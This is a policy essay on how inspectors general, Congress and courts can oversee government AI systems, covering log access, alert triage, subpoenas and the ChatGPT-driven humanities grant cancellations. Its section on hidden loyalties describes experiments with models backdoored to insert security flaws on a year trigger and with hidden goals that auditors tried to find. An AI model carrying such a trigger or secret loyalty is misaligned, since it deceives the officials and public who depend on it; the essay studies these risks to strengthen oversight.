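CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* reports that 29 of the 72 inspector general posts were vacant at the end of 2025, including 55% of the 38 that the president fills. Vacancies are an old problem, but they were less common in September 2017, when GAO counted 12 among 64 offices. In October 2025, the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* noted that the Treasury had not had a confirmed inspector general since 2019.

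Two of the vacancies matter especially for AI. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2026), which uncovered the errors in the Carter Page applications, had neither an inspector general nor a deputy in June, and an assistant inspector general was running the office. The General Services Administration, which wrote the government's AI contract clause, had no inspector general in July (GSA OIG 2026). In September, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported that temporary service in the Education Department's inspector general post had exceeded the legal limit.

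An acting inspector general has the same powers as a confirmed one. But an acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job, or could lose the temporary one, has a reason to avoid examining the president's favourite projects.

Staff at the average Cabinet department's inspector general office also fell by 19% between the end of 2024 and July 2026, and inspectors general were producing fewer reports, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. CREW found that OMB first cut off and then restricted funding for the council that coordinates their work. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, also described cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

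### A dedicated inspector general for AI

In Lawfare, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether inspectors general have the authority and skills to oversee government AI. The prosecution system draws on tax, immigration, customs and benefits records, so several inspectors general might each see only part of it. Congress could create an inspector general whose jurisdiction follows an AI system across agencies. It has created similar special inspectors general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, the 2008 bank rescue and pandemic recovery.

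A central office could also hire engineers that a small agency's inspector general couldn't afford, and have them rerun recorded models to test for bias.

The weakness of this design is that the president would have only one person to dismiss. The AI inspector general should therefore be added alongside the agency inspectors general, who should keep their own powers and access to the logs. Whether Congress could protect the new post from dismissal is a constitutional question.

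### A live copy of the log

Today an inspector general has to know that a record exists and ask for it before somebody deletes it. With a live copy, the gate that controls the AI system would send each log entry to the inspector general as the system worked. Numbering the entries would reveal any that were missing. The gate could also send a short signal every minute, even when the system was idle, so that an official couldn't disconnect the log and claim that nobody had used the system.

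Like the log, this copy should sit on a computer that the agency doesn't run. Under the Act, the agency's head supplies the inspector general's offices, equipment and communications, and the 2025 dismissals showed how quickly an agency can lock someone out. A second encrypted copy, held by an institution outside the executive branch, would remain if an acting inspector general erased the first.

Congress would also have to address a department head's power to block an inspector general's inquiries. It could let the head stop the inspector general from opening certain entries, but not from receiving them. The evidence would then still be available if a later head lifted the block.

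### Ten thousand alerts a day

Nobody could read a complete log of a large AI system. Forethought proposes software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to a body outside the agency, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. The flags would not go through the agency's head, as a seven-day letter does, but somebody would still have to check them.

Suppose a system logs a million actions a day, ten of them abusive, and a detector catches 90% of abusive actions but wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. Each day it would produce nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 alerts would point to abuse. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 209 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Offices that have lost a fifth of their staff are unlikely to hire that many.

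A second detector could recheck the flagged actions. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 108 alerts would remain. Reviewers could also start with alerts about high-stakes actions. If these actions made up 1% of the total and included eight of the ten abuses, reviewers who read only those alerts would still find about seven abuses a day.

| Alerts that people read | Number per day | Abuses found per day | Reviewers needed |
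|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10,009 | 9 | 209 |
| Alerts confirmed by a second, independent detector | 108 | 8.1 | 2–3 |
| Alerts about high-stakes actions | 107 | 7.2 | 2–3 |
| Alerts about high-stakes actions, plus 100 others at random | 207 | 7.2, plus one more every 55 days | 4–5 |

The second detector would help much less if both came from similar models and misclassified the same requests. For reading by risk, the statute or the inspector general should define which actions are high-stakes. If the agency defined them, an official could label a search of donors' tax files as routine. Reading the random alerts would uncover few abuses, but it would make hiding one among routine work riskier.

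Inspectors general could also tolerate a detector that misses more individual actions, because abuse usually takes several. If a campaign against political opponents took ten actions and the detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all ten in only about one in 1,000 campaigns. In practice the misses would be related, since an official who found wording that fooled the detector would use it again.

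An investigator may be able to recognize an order to find charges against forty named people in ten minutes. Detecting a biased ranking would take longer, possibly weeks of tests, so an office staffed only to clear alerts would miss some of the worst abuses.

### Protected routes for whistleblowers

An employee may notice what a detector misses, such as a supervisor who keeps asking for lists of donors. The Act bans reprisals against employees who take complaints to an inspector general, unless they knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. The inspector general can't reveal an employee's identity without consent unless the investigation makes this unavoidable. Each office must also appoint someone to explain these protections to staff, but intelligence agencies are exempt.

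Forethought wants Congress to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress. Legal protection may not be enough to persuade them to come forward. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that in October 2025, good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties said moves by the administration would discourage whistleblowing.

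Complete AI logs could make whistleblowing more dangerous, because they would show which employees had opened an incriminating order. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of AI tools that let employees pass information to inspectors general anonymously and untraceably. If the inspector general had a live copy of the log, an employee could pass on only an entry's number. The inspector general would then find the order in the copy, so no secret document would have to leave the agency and the search wouldn't appear in the agency's own log.

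If only three people had opened that entry, the agency might still guess who had reported it. The inspector general could make guessing harder by asking about many orders at once, or by waiting until a routine audit to ask.

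## How Congress can obtain AI records

Members of Congress can ask for AI records themselves, and committees can demand them, so Congress doesn't have to rely on inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss. But the majority party controls the strongest powers, and an administration that resists can often withhold the records for years.

### Requests, demands and the force behind them

Any member of Congress can write to an agency and ask for an AI system's logs, but the agency can ignore the letter. A committee can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over records or testify. Issuing one requires a majority vote of the committee or, under many House committees' rules, only the chair's decision.

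If an official defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold that official in contempt, a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withheld records on the president's instructions. The House can sue instead. Both chambers can also arrest people for contempt, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

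| Route | Who can start it | If the administration refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing happens automatically |
| Reporting duty | Both chambers and the president, by passing a law | Congress can see that a report is missing |
| Subpoena | A committee majority, or its chair where the rules allow | Contempt vote, then a possible prosecution or lawsuit |
| Spending condition | Both chambers and the president, usually every year | The agency loses money for the system |
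| Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit | A committee; GAO also accepts requests from its senior minority member | GAO can sue, with exceptions |
| Notice to the intelligence committees | The president, whom the law requires to give it | The committees may never learn what they missed |

A little-used statute gives the minority party another way to obtain records. Seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, can require an agency to provide information. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the House members could sue to enforce such a request, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so it is uncertain whether members can enforce these requests in court.

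Congress could include a condition in a spending bill that bars an agency from using an AI system until the agency delivers the system's logs. The president could veto the bill, but either chamber can refuse to pass one without the condition. That gives a single chamber leverage, though using it may shut down agencies that have nothing to do with the dispute.

GAO has a legal right to agency records. When an agency withholds one, GAO sends the agency's head a written request, waits 20 days, reports the refusal to the president and Congress, and can sue 20 days later. It can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The White House can also block a suit over some internal advice and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

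The president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, four from each party. Members of both parties therefore get notice without having to ask, but these rules wouldn't cover an AI system that selects people for ordinary prosecution.

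### Privilege, classification and delay

A president can resist a demand for records by claiming executive privilege, the power to keep the advice and discussions behind official decisions confidential. The privilege is strongest for the president's own conversations with close advisers, but courts can override it if the need for the information is strong enough.

No court appears to have decided whether the privilege covers a president's questions to a commercial chatbot. A president could argue that the questions reveal private thinking about a decision. A committee could reply that the privilege exists so that advisers will speak frankly, and that the prospect of disclosure doesn't change a chatbot's advice.

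Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch controls access to the files in practice. An agency could answer a request by letting two members read a classified log in a locked room, with no engineers there to interpret it, and Congress would learn little.

The dispute over Operation Fast and Furious shows how long the executive branch can resist a subpoena. In that operation, federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns and then lost track of many of the weapons. The House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Justice Department's records in October 2011. President Obama claimed privilege in June 2012, the House voted to hold the Attorney General in contempt eight days later, and the department declined to prosecute him. The House sued that August. A judge rejected the privilege claim in January 2016, and the department handed over thousands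 of pages in April, four and a half years after the subpoena. If a subpoena for AI records issued in January 2027 took as long, the committee would get them in July 2031, two and a half years after the current presidential term ends.

### The letter about Grok and Venezuela

House Democrats demanded that President Trump preserve chats with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after TIME reported on an Oval Office meeting in December 2025 (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). An official who was there said Trump spent hours questioning Grok. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation (AFP, 2026, *Does White House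 ask AI to decide policy?*).

On 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump. They argued that any prompts he or his staff had given a chatbot for official work, and the chatbot's answers, were presidential records (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They objected that he had consulted an error-prone chatbot, but not Congress, about Venezuela. They also warned that a commercial service could expose military plans and that its designers could tilt its advice.

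Raskin and Garcia requested a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November, but as members of the minority they could not compel one. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the subjects they wanted the briefing to cover: how the White House retains prompts and answers, its contracts with vendors, how it detects violations, its cybersecurity, who can access the data, and any past incidents. From the answers, a committee could learn what evidence exists and whom to subpoena for it.

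An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, AFP reported. No public reply to the briefing request had appeared by early December. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia on 9 November about the Democrats' wider plans, warning that threats of oversight could become criminal, according to ABC News' *Top White House lawyer warns Democrats that threats of oversight could be criminally probed* (2026). *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* (Gooding, 2026) reported that in a letter on 18 November he told senior Democrats that officials need not comply with their requests because the party would hold no power until January. Neither letter, as reported, addressed the chatbot request.

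An earlier request had also failed. In April, Schiff (2026) and other Democratic senators asked the White House to confirm by 8 May that it would follow the Presidential Records Act. A spokeswoman told reporters that the senators had misunderstood the policy and that important records would be preserved, according to Good Morning America. Later in May, a lawsuit by historians produced an order to follow the Act. The House Democrats' Litigation Task Force filed a brief supporting the historians, which members can do without a majority.

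### What changes in January

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Their majorities will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of Trump investigations* (2026). Garcia is expected to chair the Oversight Committee, and Raskin is in line to chair Judiciary. They could then subpoena White House aides and the company that runs Grok for answers to their questions about it.

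The company may be easier to compel than the White House, since it can't claim executive privilege. But the president could sue to stop it from complying. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about financial papers held by Trump's accountants, the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether Congress really needs a president's papers or could get the information elsewhere. A committee investigating how the White House preserves AI records would have a fairly good answer, because hardly anyone else would hold a record of the exchange.

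The election doesn't change who decides whether to prosecute contempt, and the president can still veto a bill that creates a new reporting duty. Scharf also warned that congressional subpoenas could lead the executive branch to investigate, according to CBS News' *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push* (2026).

Evidence could also disappear before January. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had deleted Signal chats to keep them from her opponents in a lawsuit, according to News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026). The judge ordered that the lost messages be presumed unfavourable to the government in that case. A congressional committee can also presume that deleted messages were unfavourable,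 but its presumption isn't binding on anyone.

### The double black box

A committee that succeeds in enforcing its subpoena may still get records it can't interpret. Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for an opaque AI system (the inner box) within a secret program (the outer box).

Congress can declare war, withhold money, demand briefings and investigate, but Rozenshtein argues that the double black box makes these checks ineffective. Congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate the AI and depend on the executive branch for information about it. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might help. Officials may be unable to tell Congress why the system chose a target, because nobody knows.

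The Grok letter describes an incident in which the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report alleged that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. They could trace the mistake to a claim in a written report. If a classified model had instead combined thousands of inputs into a single threat score, a committee might see the score but find no single statement to check.

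Oversight can probably have some effect when AI systems keep good records. Investigators can test a model for bias by rerunning it, even if nobody can explain its internal workings. But they need permission to run the test, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the model.

### Reports, searchable records and sealed audits

O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems could automate some of the reports Congress requires. For the prosecution system in the earlier example, software could send a weekly report to a committee's chair and its senior minority member at the same time. The report could give the number of people the system examined and recommended for prosecution, approvals that officials refused, changes to the model, and uses of any emergency procedure.

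A useful report would compare the people chosen with those passed over. Suppose the 500 opponents in the earlier example are the only opposition donors among the 100,000 people who broke a rule. They make up 0.5% of that group but 50% of the 1,000 recommended for prosecution. Reporting those two percentages would reveal the bias without naming anybody. But the statute would have to require that comparison in advance, and an official could instead target a group the report didn't measure, such as members of a church or readers of a newspaper.

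Agencies could also design their systems to make subpoenas easier to answer. Each log entry would have labels for its date, the official who gave the order, the legal authority and the classification level. When a subpoena arrived, the system would automatically stop deleting matching entries. The agency would then produce what it could and list every entry it withheld, with a reason. The committee could use the log's numbering to find gaps and its hashes to check that nobody had altered an entry.

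With this design, an agency couldn't use a months-long search as an excuse for delay. It wouldn't have helped much with Fast and Furious, where most of the delay came from the fight over privilege. To shorten such fights, Congress could require agencies to deposit disputed entries with a court immediately, and it could ask judges to decide these cases within a fixed period. The administration could still appeal, but it couldn't lose the evidence during the appeal.

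When the records have to stay secret, an auditor with clearance could publish a finding without releasing them. The auditor might test a classified model's rankings for political bias, then tell Congress only whether the rankings changed and by how much. If the auditor also published a hash of the full report, anyone could confirm after declassification that nobody had altered it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could show that a published percentage came from the sealed log, but not that the log was complete.

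### Testing for hidden loyalties

An audit of a model's decisions may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

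The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes both experiments in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* and argues that Congress needs its own tester. The executive branch has strong reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. AI companies may also do what they think the government wants without being ordered to, because it buys their products, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each.

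FAI would give GAO, or a new body equally insulated from the president, legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The tester would report to Congress and publish what it could. Companies might welcome this, because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that an outsider would probably find it.

The experiments support giving the tester deep access, but that would be hard to arrange. GAO already has a right to agency records, but a commercial model's weights and training data usually stay with the company, and OMB discourages agencies from demanding the weights. Congress would probably need to write that access into law and pay for secure computers, since a stolen copy of the weights could be worth billions of dollars. Testing before deployment also couldn't detect an ordinary instruction, added later by an official, to target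 donors.

### Expertise inside Congress

McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over regulation. The restriction may protect Senate data, but it leaves staff with little direct experience of the systems they are supposed to oversee. They would also struggle to search a log of a million daily actions without AI of their own.

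O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. Some staff would have clearances and secure computers for classified systems. The office would run some tests itself and check the quality of tests run by agencies and outside groups. Members of Congress could also try prototypes there.

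Congress stopped funding its nonpartisan Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Splitting the new office by party might help it survive a change of majority, because each side would have advisers it trusted, but the two staffs could also produce rival reports on every model. A rule giving both staffs the same records and test results would at least limit their disagreements to what the evidence meant. O'Keefe doubts that more resources alone would wake Congress from its "current slumber", and they wouldn't make a majority investigate its own president.

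### Leaks, partisan use and micromanagement

Each additional person who reads an AI log could leak it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so a senator who read a secret order aloud on the Senate floor would face only the Senate's own discipline. To limit this risk, committees could receive percentages and test results by default, and read individual entries only in a secure room that recorded who read what.

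A majority could also search the logs for embarrassing questions rather than abuses. Scharf accused the Democrats of seeking to "harass and aggrandize", and the Grok letter lent his accusation some support by calling Grok "Hitler-friendly" in an otherwise reasonable request about records. Fixed reports that go to both parties under every president would be harder to dismiss as harassment than a subpoena from the president's opponents. They would also continue when the president's allies held the majority and did not want to issue subpoenas.

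Members of Congress might use detailed reports to interfere in individual cases, such as by pressing prosecutors to drop a case against a donor or pursue one against a rival. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting routine reports to patterns and delaying the details of open investigations. The delay would need a fixed end date, or an official could keep a politically useful investigation open to withhold its AI records.

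## How courts review decisions made with AI

A person harmed by a government decision can challenge it in court without waiting for an inspector general or a congressional majority to act. Most lawsuits over federal agencies' decisions rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge usually works from a file that the agency compiles, so the outcome can depend on whether that file includes the instructions officials gave the AI.

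### From complaint to court order

Suppose a government AI system flags a farming company for subsidy fraud, and the Agriculture Department cancels the company's payments. To sue, the company needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the department caused and a court can remedy, and the lost payments easily qualify.

The company must also show that the action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the department must have finished deciding, and the decision must have legal consequences. Cancelling payments meets this test. A risk score that investigators use to choose whom to look at probably doesn't, so nobody could challenge a biased score until an official acted on it.

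The department then files the administrative record, which should contain everything its decision-makers considered. There is normally no trial. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the judge can uphold the decision only for the reasons the department gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it with new ones later. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the department must have examined the relevant data and explained how the facts led to its decision. The Reagan administration failed this test when it scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that drivers would detach the belts, but never considered requiring airbags alone.

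If the company wins, the judge usually cancels the decision and sends the matter back to the department, which can make the same decision again and give better reasons. A language model can write those reasons in seconds, even if officials made the decision on other grounds. A well-argued explanation is weaker evidence of careful thought than it was in 1983, so judges have more reason to look at the instructions that came before it.

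The APA would rarely help the people in the prosecution example, because courts generally don't use it to review decisions to prosecute. A defendant can claim selective prosecution in the criminal case itself. But in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants can't get prosecutors' files to support this claim without some evidence that prosecutors declined to prosecute similar people. The AI's full ranking would be the best evidence of this, but it is in those files.

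### Looking behind the official reasons

Judges presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows they haven't. This presumption of regularity extends to the administrative record, so a judge will normally accept an agency's word that the record is complete.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Memphis residents challenged a highway through a public park. The transportation secretary had approved it without giving reasons, and the department defended the decision with statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court said that those statements were not enough and that the trial judge could make officials testify if the record didn't explain their decision. Where officials had made formal findings, though, challengers would need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a judge could question the officials about their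 thinking.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the challengers had internal documents showing that he had wanted it soon after taking office and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Court found his stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

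The presumption of regularity makes less sense for a model's output. Officials take an oath and can lose their jobs for misconduct, which gives judges some reason to trust them, but neither applies to a model. A judge could presume that an official had checked the output, but in the most detailed American case so far, nobody had checked it.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and other recipients, worth over $100 million. The agency told recipients by letter that it was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. When scholars' and writers' groups sued, the government filed an administrative record of 27 documents, which didn't show who had chosen the grants to cancel or how.

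The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) temporarily blocked the cancellations in July, finding that they probably violated the First Amendment and the APA. But Judge Colleen McMahon wasn't yet persuaded that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, had acted without legal authority, because there was little evidence of what it had done.

In December Judge McMahon found that the government had not searched for the record in good faith. Her order in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2025) required a search of DOGE's files, including messages on any app, and testimony from four officials. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. In March McMahon let the groups repost videos of some of the testimony, so the public could watch it, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

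The new evidence showed that a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]?", requesting a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments and for a project to preserve old Boston Pops concert recordings. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading program for veterans in West Texas.

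The process flagged 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI. The government couldn't name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's chairperson, who needs Senate confirmation. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He objected to some of the cancellations but emailed Fox that "it's your decision", and DOGE sent the letters under his name. The agency formally had an approver, but the people directing the AI could ignore him.

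In May 2026, McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The argument that had looked weak the previous July succeeded because of the additional evidence. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and held that officials who choose the tool, write the question and adopt the answers are responsible for the result. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, but its reasoning would apply to almost any government AI system.

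McMahon did not decide the APA claim. The Supreme Court had suggested in two 2025 emergency orders that APA challenges to cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision. Her judgment therefore rests on discrimination and DOGE's lack of authority, not on poor reasoning behind the cuts. If McDonald had used ChatGPT himself and made careless but politically neutral cuts, the grant recipients would have had a much weaker case.

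The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every affected recipient, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. In August an appeals court blocked a mass freeze of other Biden-era grants, but likewise said courts couldn't force agencies to pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). So a scholar who took unpaid leave to write a book could win in court and still have no income.

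### Whether prompts belong in the record

Under the standard McMahon applied, the record should include all material that decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". Fox's question to ChatGPT contained the test for cancelling a grant, and ChatGPT's answers supplied the reasons. McMahon listed the lack of any material about AI among the gaps in the original record.

Standing instructions to an AI system are a harder case because the official who relies on an answer may never have read them. But they shape the answer, so the official considers them indirectly. The same argument applies to the model version and the data the system searched. An agency could reasonably leave an employee's unrelated chats out of the record.

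The 27 documents mentioned DOGE but included none of its files, which helped show that the set was incomplete. If an official directed an AI alone inside one agency, the documents might give no such sign that anything was missing. Instead of relying on such signs, judges could require each agency to state under oath whether it used AI in the decision and, if so, to file the prompts and outputs.

An agency can resist disclosure by claiming the deliberative-process privilege, which protects advice and drafts that precede a decision so that officials can speak frankly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that these privileged documents are not part of the record unless there is evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. In November 2025, the government made a similar argument in a Massachusetts case about staff cuts and said it didn't even have to list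 such documents, according to a ruling published by FindLaw.

The privilege makes sense when an official asks a chatbot for arguments against a draft policy, but it fits Fox's question poorly because he was applying a rule to more than a thousand grants, not asking what the rule should be. Courts have also long held that the privilege doesn't protect reasoning an agency adopts as its own, and DOGE copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists it used to cancel grants.

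In February, Judge McMahon rejected all of the government's remaining privilege claims, which covered 96 documents, in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). The government had claimed attorney-client privilege even for 36 documents that involved no lawyer, arguing that officials at several agencies shared the aim of cancelling grants lawfully. She replied that this theory would make all routine coordination between agencies privileged. She also held that including a lawyer on an email chain isn't enough to make it privileged, so officials can't protect a prompt just by copying in a lawyer.

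### State secrets

The state-secrets privilege is harder to overcome. A department's head must claim it personally, and the judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the challenger can't get the evidence, however badly they need it, and the judge may have to dismiss the case.

The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment.

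A classified AI system's log would often contain real secrets, such as its data sources. But a department could also claim the state secrets privilege to hide an order to search a senator's messages. A judge who accepted that claim without reading the order would repeat the Supreme Court's mistake in *United States v. Reynolds*.

### An unexplained formula and a secret risk model

The outcomes of two older cases about automated decisions depended on whether anyone outside the government could check those decisions. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho residents with developmental disabilities challenged a formula the state used to set their care budgets. The state had cut some budgets without explaining why, and at first it called the formula a trade secret. After a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, experts found serious flaws. The state had built it from old records and discarded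 about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps.

In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula and the state's procedures violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. People couldn't contest a number that nobody had explained to them. By then the case had taken four years. The formula was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet, so an expert could find its faults once it was disclosed. But a benefit recipient would learn almost nothing from the billions of weights in a language model. A useful explanation would identify the facts that counted against the person and let an expert test how the result changes without them.

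The Dutch SyRI system combined government data, such as tax, benefits and housing records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The state wouldn't reveal the risk model, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection, and it didn't automatically tell people they had been flagged. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the system too opaque for anyone to verify it or check whether it discriminated. The government didn't appeal.

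The Dutch court held the state's secrecy about SyRI against the state. It let civil society groups challenge the law without proving that SyRI had harmed a particular person, and it struck the law down without requiring evidence of a biased result. An American court would probably have dismissed the groups' case for lack of standing.

Agencies also use AI to write regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern by July 2026 that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The APA doesn't prohibit AI drafting, but agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. If an AI summary of 100,000 comments leaves out a serious objection and officials never learn of it, the rule could fail the *State Farm* test.

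Judges have trouble finding out whether officials thought about a rule. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said judges shouldn't question the official about how he had done so. An official who signs an AI-written rule without reading it might therefore go undetected, unless a log shows that nobody opened the underlying documents.

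### Limits on what courts can do

Many people will never learn that an AI system affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others challenged surveillance under Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. The government knew whose messages it had collected but didn't have to say. A company that an AI system secretly ranked high for audits would face the same problem.

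Even a prompt lawsuit may be too late. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelans it was deporting under a 1798 wartime law. The planes landed in El Salvador anyway, and more than 130 of the men went to prison there. The government later claimed the state-secrets privilege over details of the flights, and in April the Supreme Court held that the men had sued in the wrong court. The flights took hours, but an AI system with access to the banks could freeze a thousand accounts before a lawyer could draft a complaint.

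Courts have lost some of their power to protect people who haven't sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The ruling left open class actions and the power under the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside a rule for everyone.

AI may make class actions easier to bring. A class needs a common question, which is hard to find when hundreds of local managers each use their own judgment. McMahon certified a class of grant recipients because the same people had applied the same process to all of them, and it didn't matter whether ChatGPT had classified any particular grant correctly. A ranking system that applies one instruction to 100,000 people is open to a class action for the same reason.

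The government can sometimes end a case by withdrawing the challenged policy. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reported that an appeals court threw out an order against a White House funding freeze because the administration had rescinded the memo behind it. An agency could similarly delete a contested instruction to its AI when someone sues. Courts can continue with a case if the agency seems likely to repeat its conduct, but the challenger would find that hard to predict without seeing later versions of the instructions.

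Judges are most reluctant to intervene in military and intelligence decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime from judicial review. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda figure in Yemen, sued to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, partly because he thought the Constitution left such decisions to the elected branches. A drone killed al-Awlaki the next year. A court would probably also decline to review a target chosen with AI, so safeguards on those systems have to work without judges.

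One argument for courts deferring to agencies is that agencies know more than judges. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in Lawfare whether that argument would still hold if AI gave courts comparable expertise. AI might do so for technical questions such as a chemical's safety, but it wouldn't give a judge the intelligence that a department refused to share.

### Preserving and examining the evidence

A challenger can ask for a preservation order on the day of filing. For a government AI system, the order should cover the prompts, standing instructions, outputs, tool logs and model version, and bind the vendor as well as the agency. It can't recover anything the vendor has already deleted under a zero-retention contract.

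Penalties for lost evidence are also weak. Some officials in the humanities case used self-deleting Signal messages, but McMahon refused to penalize the government. The challengers had won without the messages, and they hadn't proved that the officials intended to keep evidence from them. A federal judge generally needs proof of that intent before presuming that lost electronic evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Congress could reverse this burden for high-stakes actions, so that a judge would presume a missing AI log supported the challenger unless the agency showed an innocent cause.

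A judge can inspect disputed material alone, as McMahon did with some of the documents in February. This protects secrets and would prevent another *Reynolds*, but the challenger can't point out what the judge has missed. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue the challenger's side. The judge might also need technical help, since a prompt may look harmless until someone sees which data the system could search.

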